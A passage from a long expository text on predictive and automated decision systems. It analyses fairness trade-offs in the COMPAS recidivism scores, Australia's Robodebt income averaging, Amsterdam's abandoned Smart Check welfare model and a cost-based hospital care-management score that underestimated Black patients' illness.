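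The difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants in Broward County. If COMPAS had performed with its overall predictive value (61 percent) and false negative rate (37 percent) in both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 percent and 23 percent.

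Under the theorem, if base rates differ across groups and predictions are imperfect, no method can equalize predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates across those groups at the same time. The only exceptions are useless rules, such as flagging nobody. The theorem applies to any method of sorting people into two classes, including a judge's intuition.

Someone still has to choose which measure to give up. In the example, a developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 and keep the predictive value at 0.6, but the score would then miss 74 percent of that group's reoffenders. Alternatively, a court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. Two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their race, which would be hard to defend under American law. Once someone has made the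 choice, developers can adjust the score to fit it. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, a 2025 British research project, describes models that its developers altered to satisfy at least one definition of fairness.

Which error rate matters most depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to jail, someone who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate. If it leads to an offer of drug treatment, a false alarm does that person little harm, and those whom the score misses have more reason to complain. Chouldechova limits the argument about unequal harm to cases where a high score brings a stricter penalty.

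The theorem also takes the base rates as given, and these are rates of re-arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing. A police force could change these rates by changing its patrols, even though no engineer can change the arithmetic.

### Seven flaws and eight systems

Wang and colleagues argue more broadly against predictive optimization, the use of machine predictions about people's futures to make decisions about them. They searched 387 news articles, research papers, data-science competitions and other documents, including the top 100 New York Times results for "algorithm", and found 47 possible cases. They chose eight that were widespread and still in use, seriously affected people's lives, and had enough documentation to study.

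COMPAS was one of the eight systems. The others predict child maltreatment (in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania), job performance (HireVue), dropping out of college (Navigate), repayment of loans (Upstart), suicide (Facebook), medical risk (ImpactPro, which used health costs as its label) and life insurance risk (Velogica). The researchers checked each system for seven flaws. The table shows how the flaws appear in criminal risk scores and what engineers might do about them.

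| Flaw | In criminal risk scores | Possible technical fix |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Higher bail, set because of a high score, can itself make reoffending more likely | Trials that measure the effects of decisions |
| The label does not match the construct | Re-arrest stands in for crime | A narrower label, at a cost in accuracy |
| The training data do not match the place of use | COMPAS relied partly on data from 2004 and 2005 | Local data and regular updating |
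| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS | None known |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | False positive rates differ by race | Equalising one measure at the expense of another |
| People cannot contest the result | Defendants cannot correct the criminal history that the software uses | A simple, published formula, though an appeal also needs someone to hear it |
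| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Defendants can give false answers to questions about their attitudes | Using records instead of a questionnaire |

The last flaw is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. On the COMPAS questionnaire, defendants say whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and even its developer, Northpointe, accepts that some people may fake their answers.

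Wang and colleagues report that all seven flaws apply to all eight systems, but their evidence is uneven. For COMPAS, they found studies demonstrating six of the seven. For Velogica, they relied on research about similar systems or on their own reasoning for all seven, partly because its developer discloses so little. The eight systems are also prominent ones, so findings about them are weak evidence about the other 39. The better argument for generalising is that the flaws arise from steps every such project must take, such as choosing a label and collecting past data.

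They also say that technical fixes cannot avoid the flaws, which seems too strong for several of the flaws. The PSA already has a published formula and no questionnaire, but it does suffer from mismatched data. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, and in some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of that in the original cases. Judges there received exaggerated warnings and detained too many people, but recalculating the risk with local data could correct the exaggeration.

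Wang and colleagues recommend using simpler models and measuring the effects of decisions, but add that each such change moves a system slightly away from predictive optimization as they define it. Their claim is therefore partly a matter of definition. A court that replaces a secret model with a published points table still wants the same forecast for the same purpose, so the change is a worthwhile technical fix in the sense used here. Such changes don't fix the gap between arrest and crime, the conflict between measures of fairness, or the limits of prediction. Because of these remaining flaws, Wang and colleagues would require developers to justify a system before anyone uses it.

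### How predictable lives are

The best test of those limits was a competition to predict outcomes for families rather than crime. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published its results in 2020. They used data from the Fragile Families study, which followed several thousand American children from birth, interviewing their parents and testing the children at intervals. They gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years up to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers held back the answers for part of the sample.

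The best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Three of the variables described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was usually an earlier measurement of the outcome.

The result is strong evidence that detailed records and modern methods do not guarantee accurate forecasts, but weaker evidence that accurate forecasts are impossible. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and the interviewers may not have asked the right questions. The causes could also be events after age 9, such as an illness or a new teacher, which no earlier record would contain.

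In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, objected that they had probably developed and tested the formula on the same data, which would make it look more accurate than it was. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. They suggest that the complex methods have little information to use, because a typical file contains only a few facts, such as age, criminal history and employment.

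### The statistician's defence

The low limit on how accurately future crime can be predicted is a reason to distrust risk scores, but it applies to judges too. The case for risk scores rests on how they compare with judges, and on research that began with Paul Meehl in 1954. As the first section described, later reviews found that statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts.

Recht explains the finding with a short proof. Put everyone with the same recorded facts into one group, and let q be the share of that group who reoffend. Someone who knows only those facts must give everyone in the group the same forecast, p. If we score forecasts by their squared distance from the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), the average error is

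q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. The best forecast is therefore the group's rate of reoffending. A statistical rule estimates that rate from how often similar people reoffended before, which is the best guide to it. Other scoring methods may have a different best forecast, but it still depends only on the rate.

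Suppose 60 of every 100 men with a certain record reoffend. A rule that predicts reoffending for all of them is right 60 percent of the time. A psychiatrist who knows this rate and predicts that 60 of the 100 will reoffend, but chooses them using hunches that carry no information, will be right only 52 percent of the time. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is error that neither the rule nor the psychiatrist can remove without new facts about the men.

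The proof also shows when an expert can outperform the rule. If the psychiatrist learns something missing from the file that divides the men into two groups with different rates, the old rule is no longer the best. Meehl accepted this, but insisted on checking how often such insights are correct. That check is also an average, and Recht objects to the whole comparison because it relies on averages. Recht also warns that statistical rules become less accurate as the population changes, and that people who defer to them for long enough lose the skill to notice when the rules are wrong.

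Experiments on reoffending give qualified support to statistical prediction. Dressel and Farid paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later study published in 2020, reports that these participants were right 62 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. Critics took this as proof that the software was worthless. But the participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges almost never do. When the 2020 study repeated the experiment, the results were similar under the original conditions, but the algorithms outperformed participants who got no feedback.

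### Judges compared with algorithms

Comparing a score with judges' decisions is harder because courts only learn what released defendants do. When a judge jails someone an algorithm would have released, nobody knows what that person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way around it with New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour was on record. They had an algorithm choose which of these defendants to jail until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's, then compared its choices with that judge's.

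In the researchers' simulation of a city-wide policy, the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people than judges did, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. It could have reduced racial disparities in jailing at the same time. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants while jailing others who posed much less risk.

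This result is the strongest evidence for risk scores, and it avoids the worst problem with COMPAS. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, and courts record failures to appear directly, so the label closely matched what judges were supposed to predict. But the result comes from a simulation in which judges always follow the algorithm, and real judges can overrule it.

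Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happened when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. At the same rate of release, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and almost 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, their discretion raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. This is good evidence for both of Meehl's claims, that most hunches add noise and that a few experts notice important facts the algorithm misses.

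In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave a judge the PSA's recommendation in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. The judge agreed with the recommendation slightly more often when shown it, but made no fewer mistakes about who would miss court or commit a crime. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

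The two results may be compatible. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with the algorithm at equal rates of release, which tests only how well each ranks defendants. In Dane County, the algorithm was also stricter than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see the PSA, its formula recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, and the judge imposed it on 25 percent. A sound ranking with too low a threshold for bail would produce this pattern. If that is the explanation, a county could improve the advice by raising the threshold. That is an easy technical fix, but officials would first have to agree on how much risk to accept.

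### From predicting to helping

Both sides in these comparisons assume that the court has a fixed list of responses and only has to match them to the right people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong starting point. It proposes judging a system by whether it leaves people better off than the available alternatives would, including simple rules, a judge working alone or spending the money on something else. The paper's many contributors include Recht, Ben-Michael and all four researchers who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*.

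Failure to appear in court illustrates the difference. A score can identify people likely to miss a hearing, and a judge can then jail them. But some people miss hearings because they forget or cannot get time off work, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced failures to appear. A court that only predicted who would miss a hearing would not have discovered this, however accurate its predictions became.

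Similar predictions can also be used to decide whom to help. In Johnson County, Kansas, mental health workers had time to contact only some of the people who might benefit, so researchers built a model to predict who would return to jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a field trial in which more than half of the highest-risk group returned to jail within a year, and outreach was most effective among those at highest risk. Few of the objections to COMPAS apply to this model. The county wanted to prevent returns to jail, which the records measure directly, so the label fits the construct even if policing is unfair. If the model flags someone by mistake, that person receives an unnecessary offer of help.

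Help does not always work for people at high risk. Liu and colleagues mention a programme at Georgia State University in which advisers used data to guide their support for students. It raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial, but Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out of school seems to have had little or no effect. To decide whom to help, a developer needs to estimate how each person would respond, which requires a trial. *Triage Score* (2026) applies this approach to bail, using a randomised trial in Utah to develop a score that accounts for what a defendant would do under different decisions.

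Using a system to help defendants rather than detain them is not a technical fix. It addresses more of the objections than any change to the model does, but it doesn't help the judge decide whom to release, which was the original question.

### The European ban and American practice

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling them or by assessing their personality traits and characteristics. A recital bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have actually done. It lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that should not be enough on their own to judge someone. Because this objection applies even to accurate predictions, improving a model's accuracy would not exempt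 it from the ban.

The word "solely" limits the ban a great deal. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The Act separately classes tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk, rather than forbidding them all. A score based largely on past convictions and then reviewed by a judge or an official would probably fall into that category. The ban generally does not cover predictions about places, such as which streets will have burglaries, because they do not concern a particular person.

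Catalonia still requires a risk assessment before a prisoner's final release, and its prisons use a tool called RisCanvi. Trained staff can overrule the score. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and explained why, but prosecutors quoted the original score to oppose parole. Requiring that a human have the final say does not stop other people from using the score.

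The United States has no national ban of this kind. By 2019 more than 60 percent of Americans lived in places that used risk assessment tools before trial, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite. When New Jersey almost abolished cash bail in 2017, it required judges to consider a risk score but left the decision to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them.

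How much a judge can add to a formula depends on the procedure. *Triage Score* describes how a judge in Utah makes the first decision about release from paper files alone, while also deciding whether there was probable cause for the arrest. The defendant is not there to point out a mistake in the file, and the judge sees little that a formula could not use. Meehl expected formulas to do at least as well as people in that situation.

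## Finding welfare fraud and overpayment

Governments also run automated checks on people who claim welfare. In one respect this is easier than scoring defendants, because the checks concern facts rather than forecasts. An official with the payslips can usually find out whether a claimant declared their earnings correctly. Two such public systems still failed. Australia's Robodebt applied a crude rule to hundreds of thousands of people for more than four years. Amsterdam spent years building a machine-learning model called Smart Check, tested it for bias and abandoned it after a short pilot.

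### How averaging created debts

In mid-2015 the Australian government launched a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to find and recover overpaid benefits. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion (in Australian dollars, like all the sums below), according to the extracts from the official inquiry in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme used no machine learning. Benefits in Australia depend on fortnightly earnings, which recipients report to the payment agency, Centrelink. The tax office's income figures usually covered a whole year. To compare them with the reported earnings, the software spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

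Suppose someone earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefit for the other 13, earning nothing. The tax record shows $19,500 for the year, which averages $750 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported no earnings while on benefit, but averaging makes it look as if they hid $750 in each of those fortnights.

If a hypothetical benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, someone earning $750 a fortnight would be entitled to only $300. The scheme would therefore demand that a person who owes nothing repay $300 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $3,900 in total.

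Suppose a second person does cheat. They claim benefit for 13 fortnights while secretly earning $1,500 a fortnight, then stop claiming and earn nothing for the rest of the year. They were entitled to no benefit and owe $7,800. But averaging gives them the same $3,900 debt as the first person, because their yearly income and number of fortnights on benefit are the same.

Averaging cannot distinguish the two because a yearly total does not record when the money came in. Robodebt made no predictions, so the seven flaws of predictive optimization hardly apply to it. But the second of the five assumptions set out at the beginning, that the data carry a signal, was false. A neural network given the same yearly totals would have had the same problem.

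The method works for people whose pay never changes, but few such people need benefits for part of the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to have them, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

This conceptual fault had a technical fix. Officials could have used payslips or bank records to establish what each person earned in each fortnight, and the scheme could still have looked for overpayments. The repaired scheme might have been accurate, but it would not have delivered the savings the government wanted it for. The Canberra Times reports the inquiry's finding that a senior official knew those savings depended on averaging and kept quiet about the misleading proposal.

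### Court rulings, refunds and compensation

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Other counts are 443,000, in Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, and 433,000, from a minister quoted in The New Daily (2023). The New Daily also reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. In 2017 Centrelink took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of one of them, Felicity de Somerville, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

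Individual appeals did not stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The government did not abandon averaging until November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised.

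In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the settlement's $112 million was interest for some of the victims, and that the government also accepted declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. The commission found that averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income (summarised in Robodebt Royal Commission, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

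The inquiry also uncovered evidence not considered in the 2021 settlement, and the victims' lawyers appealed in 2024. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for running the payments. SBS calls it the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

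About 125,000 people, fewer than a third of those the scheme charged, registered for a share, an average of $3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, and those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. By the time of the new settlement, the scheme had cost the government more than $2.4 billion (The New Daily, 2026), considerably more than the government had once hoped to save.

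### Whether Robodebt was also misuse

Some officials knew the scheme had a legal problem before it began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging would require a change in the law. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, but reversed this after a former High Court judge reviewed the matter. It published its findings in March 2026.

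The NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, intentionally misled the policy department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for the Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official at the policy department, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), she left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's reply to the Ombudsman's first request. The NACC referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the other evidence was insufficient.

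The NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister. Morrison says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the investigation confirmed income averaging was a longstanding practice. If so, the false assumption was older than the software, which applied it to far more people.

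Even so, Robodebt was not misuse in the sense used here, because recovering overpaid benefits is a legitimate purpose and the system did not work. It was not mainly a malfunction either, because the software averaged incomes as its makers intended. It did have some ordinary faults. For instance, researchers at the University of Queensland found that the program could not handle differences in how the two agencies' databases spelled an employer's name.

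The deception explains how the scheme reached the Cabinet and why it lasted, but not why the debts were wrong. If the officials had been candid and parliament had changed the law to permit averaging, the scheme would have been legal, but a person who earned $1,500 for half a year would still have received a bill for money they did not owe. Honest officials might well have prevented the harm, though, by telling ministers what was wrong in time to stop it.

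### Smart Check's label and first results

Amsterdam's officials knew about failures of this kind. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government was using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. National officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and meant to do better. The city later gave the system's code and test results to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in June 2025.

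When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening, and people would still make the final decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of them, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as protecting vulnerable people from debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back.

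The model was meant to predict whether an application contained an error serious enough to matter. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether caseworkers had judged the application "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was subjective. If caseworkers had been more suspicious of one group, the model could learn the same pattern.

The model scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

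The table compares how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 18% | 14% |
| Of those not worth investigating, share flagged | 44% | 26% |
| Of those flagged, share not worth investigating | 33% | 40% |

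The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that staff had judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, against 47 percent of the Dutch. Because these base rates differed, Chouldechova's theorem applied, and the city had to choose which measure to equalise. It chose the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

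By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers the same way. They were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

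### Reweighting the training data

Engineers can give some training examples more weight than others when a model learns. Among applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating, Amsterdam's team gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applicants whom staff had cleared, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and suspicion, so relying on facts correlated with nationality would do less to improve the model's predictions in training.

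The fix worked as intended in the next tests, where the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that correcting one disparity had widened others. The error rate among flagged people now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse.

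Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a similar problem. Equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee it for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular district. Dividing the groups further leaves fewer cases to test in each, so bias becomes harder to detect.

### The live pilot

The city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The journalists found that it flagged more people than the old procedure and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, reversing the pattern of the first version.

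The city's published summary, on the municipal research site openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

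One of the faults had a simple cause. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. A score means something different in the two groups. If the score is a sound probability for the training data, and the groups differ only in their base rates, the correction is

real odds = odds from the score × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)],

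where b is the real base rate and t is the rate in the training data. A score of 0.56 gives odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. With t at 50 percent and b at 7 percent, the real odds are 0.096, a probability of about 9 percent. To flag only people with a real probability of 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These are rough figures, since 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged and not the share who deserved it, but they show why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports also thought that a higher threshold would easily have solved this problem.

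The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applicants, half of them wrongly, and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A gap of 22 percent would mean that 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged. If the errors fell on men and women at random, a gap at least that large would still appear about four times in ten.

None of these tests could reveal an error that the investigators shared, because staff also decided who counted as wrongly flagged. The annotators' labels in emotion recognition have the same problem.

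### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, and others on the team did not think the results justified scrapping Smart Check and wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers who were also biased. "It's a bit like no decision," he said. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. But Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

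The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the system from the start and had always said that the existing procedure discriminated too.

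The council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which even a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions only slightly. Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

### A false premise or a weak model

De Zwart thought Smart Check had unfixable problems. In particular, he doubted whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it fundamentally cannot predict. That objection applies better to a risk score for defendants than to Smart Check, which estimated whether an application already submitted contained a mistake. Such mistakes exist, investigators can find many of them, and some facts about an applicant probably make them more likely. This premise is very different from Robodebt's, which simple arithmetic can refute.

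The pilot is better evidence of a weak model. The city trained the model on only 3,400 cases, used a subjective label, and set a threshold unsuited to the people it would screen. All of these faults have technical fixes. For example, several investigators could judge each case independently, and the city could raise the threshold. De Koning's request for another year was therefore reasonable on engineering grounds.

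The best fix for the data, however, raises a moral problem. Past investigations cover only people whom somebody already suspected, so to learn about everyone else, the city would have to investigate randomly chosen applicants. If 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random investigations would find about 30 cases of fraud and subject about 970 other people to scrutiny, though some of them would have made honest mistakes. Until 2007, Amsterdam accepted a similar burden by visiting the home of every applicant.

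Engineering could not have met the alderman's condition either. A test on a limited number of people can show that a bias is probably small, but it cannot prove that there is none, and the caseworkers had already failed the same test. If the city had asked only whether Smart Check treated people better than its staff did, it could have found out through a longer trial comparing both on the same applications. The Participation Council's main objection would still have applied after such a trial, because it was about whether the city should profile every applicant to catch a few, which even an accurate model does.

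### When better prediction helps

De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) examine when better prediction helps such a public service. An agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population but can screen only a share α of it. It can either improve its predictions or hire more staff to screen more people.

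They measure the quality of predictions by R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions explain. If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, the agency finds this share of the worst-off:

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β, where ρ = √R².

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a point on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that the prediction and the outcome both fall below their respective points. The table applies the formula to an agency looking for the worst-off fifth of a population.

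| | Share screened (α) | Quality of prediction (R²) | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
| More screening | 40% | 0.25 | 69% |
| Better prediction | 20% | 0.45 | 54% |

Doubling the number of people screened raises the share found by 25 percentage points, and the better model raises it by about 11. The ratio of these gains, called the prediction-access ratio, is about 2.4. Expanding screening is therefore the better investment here unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

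Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call better prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because it matters most at the two extremes. An agency gains a great deal from its first rough model if it has no useful predictions, and it gains from removing the last errors if its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough staff to screen everyone in need. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can screen no more people than are in need, a small expansion of screening helps at least as much as an equal improvement in R². Most existing systems are in this range, with an R² of about 0.2. The researchers found the same pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, whom they ranked by risk of long-term unemployment.

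The calculation assumes that screening someone who does not need help is harmless. This is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but false for a fraud investigation. If Amsterdam had doubled its investigations, it would have found more errors, but it would also have demanded bank statements from many more people who had done nothing wrong. A fraud office therefore has more reason than a job centre to want an accurate model.

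An algorithm like the one de Zwart proposed would meet the assumption much better. For that purpose, the city would probably find more people by using a rough model and adding staff than by spending years refining the model. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, recalled a colleague making a similar suggestion, that the city could have used Smart Check's budget to hire more people to contact residents in person.

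## Medical scores that used cost for illness and race for biology

American hospitals also have to choose whom to help with a limited staff. Many run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and use a score to pick the patients. One widely used score measured how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Another formula, for estimating how well the kidneys work, treated race as a biological fact about the patient. Both tools did harm while working as their makers intended, but in each case researchers found a way to replace the faulty assumption and keep the tool.

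### Why the score predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the care-management score at a large academic hospital. They had the software's inputs and outputs as well as patients' medical records, a combination outsiders seldom get for a commercial product. They did not name the product, but New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, owned by a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

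The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. Patients with predicted costs above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

The developers wanted to measure need for care and used cost as the label. This seemed reasonable. No database records need, so they had to use a substitute. Every insurance claim has a price, and sick people generally use more care. The programme was also partly meant to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills seemed to offer the largest savings. Other developers did the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

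### Sicker patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. They first found that the score predicted cost equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who tested only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

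The result was very different when they compared the score with illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 percent difference in death rates.

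The cause was lower spending on Black patients, who cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Every patient in the study was insured, so lack of insurance does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients had trouble with transport, childcare or time off work, and that patients' distrust and doctors' prejudices also reduced the care Black patients received. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit late treatment.

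A model that predicts cost accurately must therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. More records of the same kind would not have revealed the error, as with the tutoring visits at the invented university.

### What a new label changed

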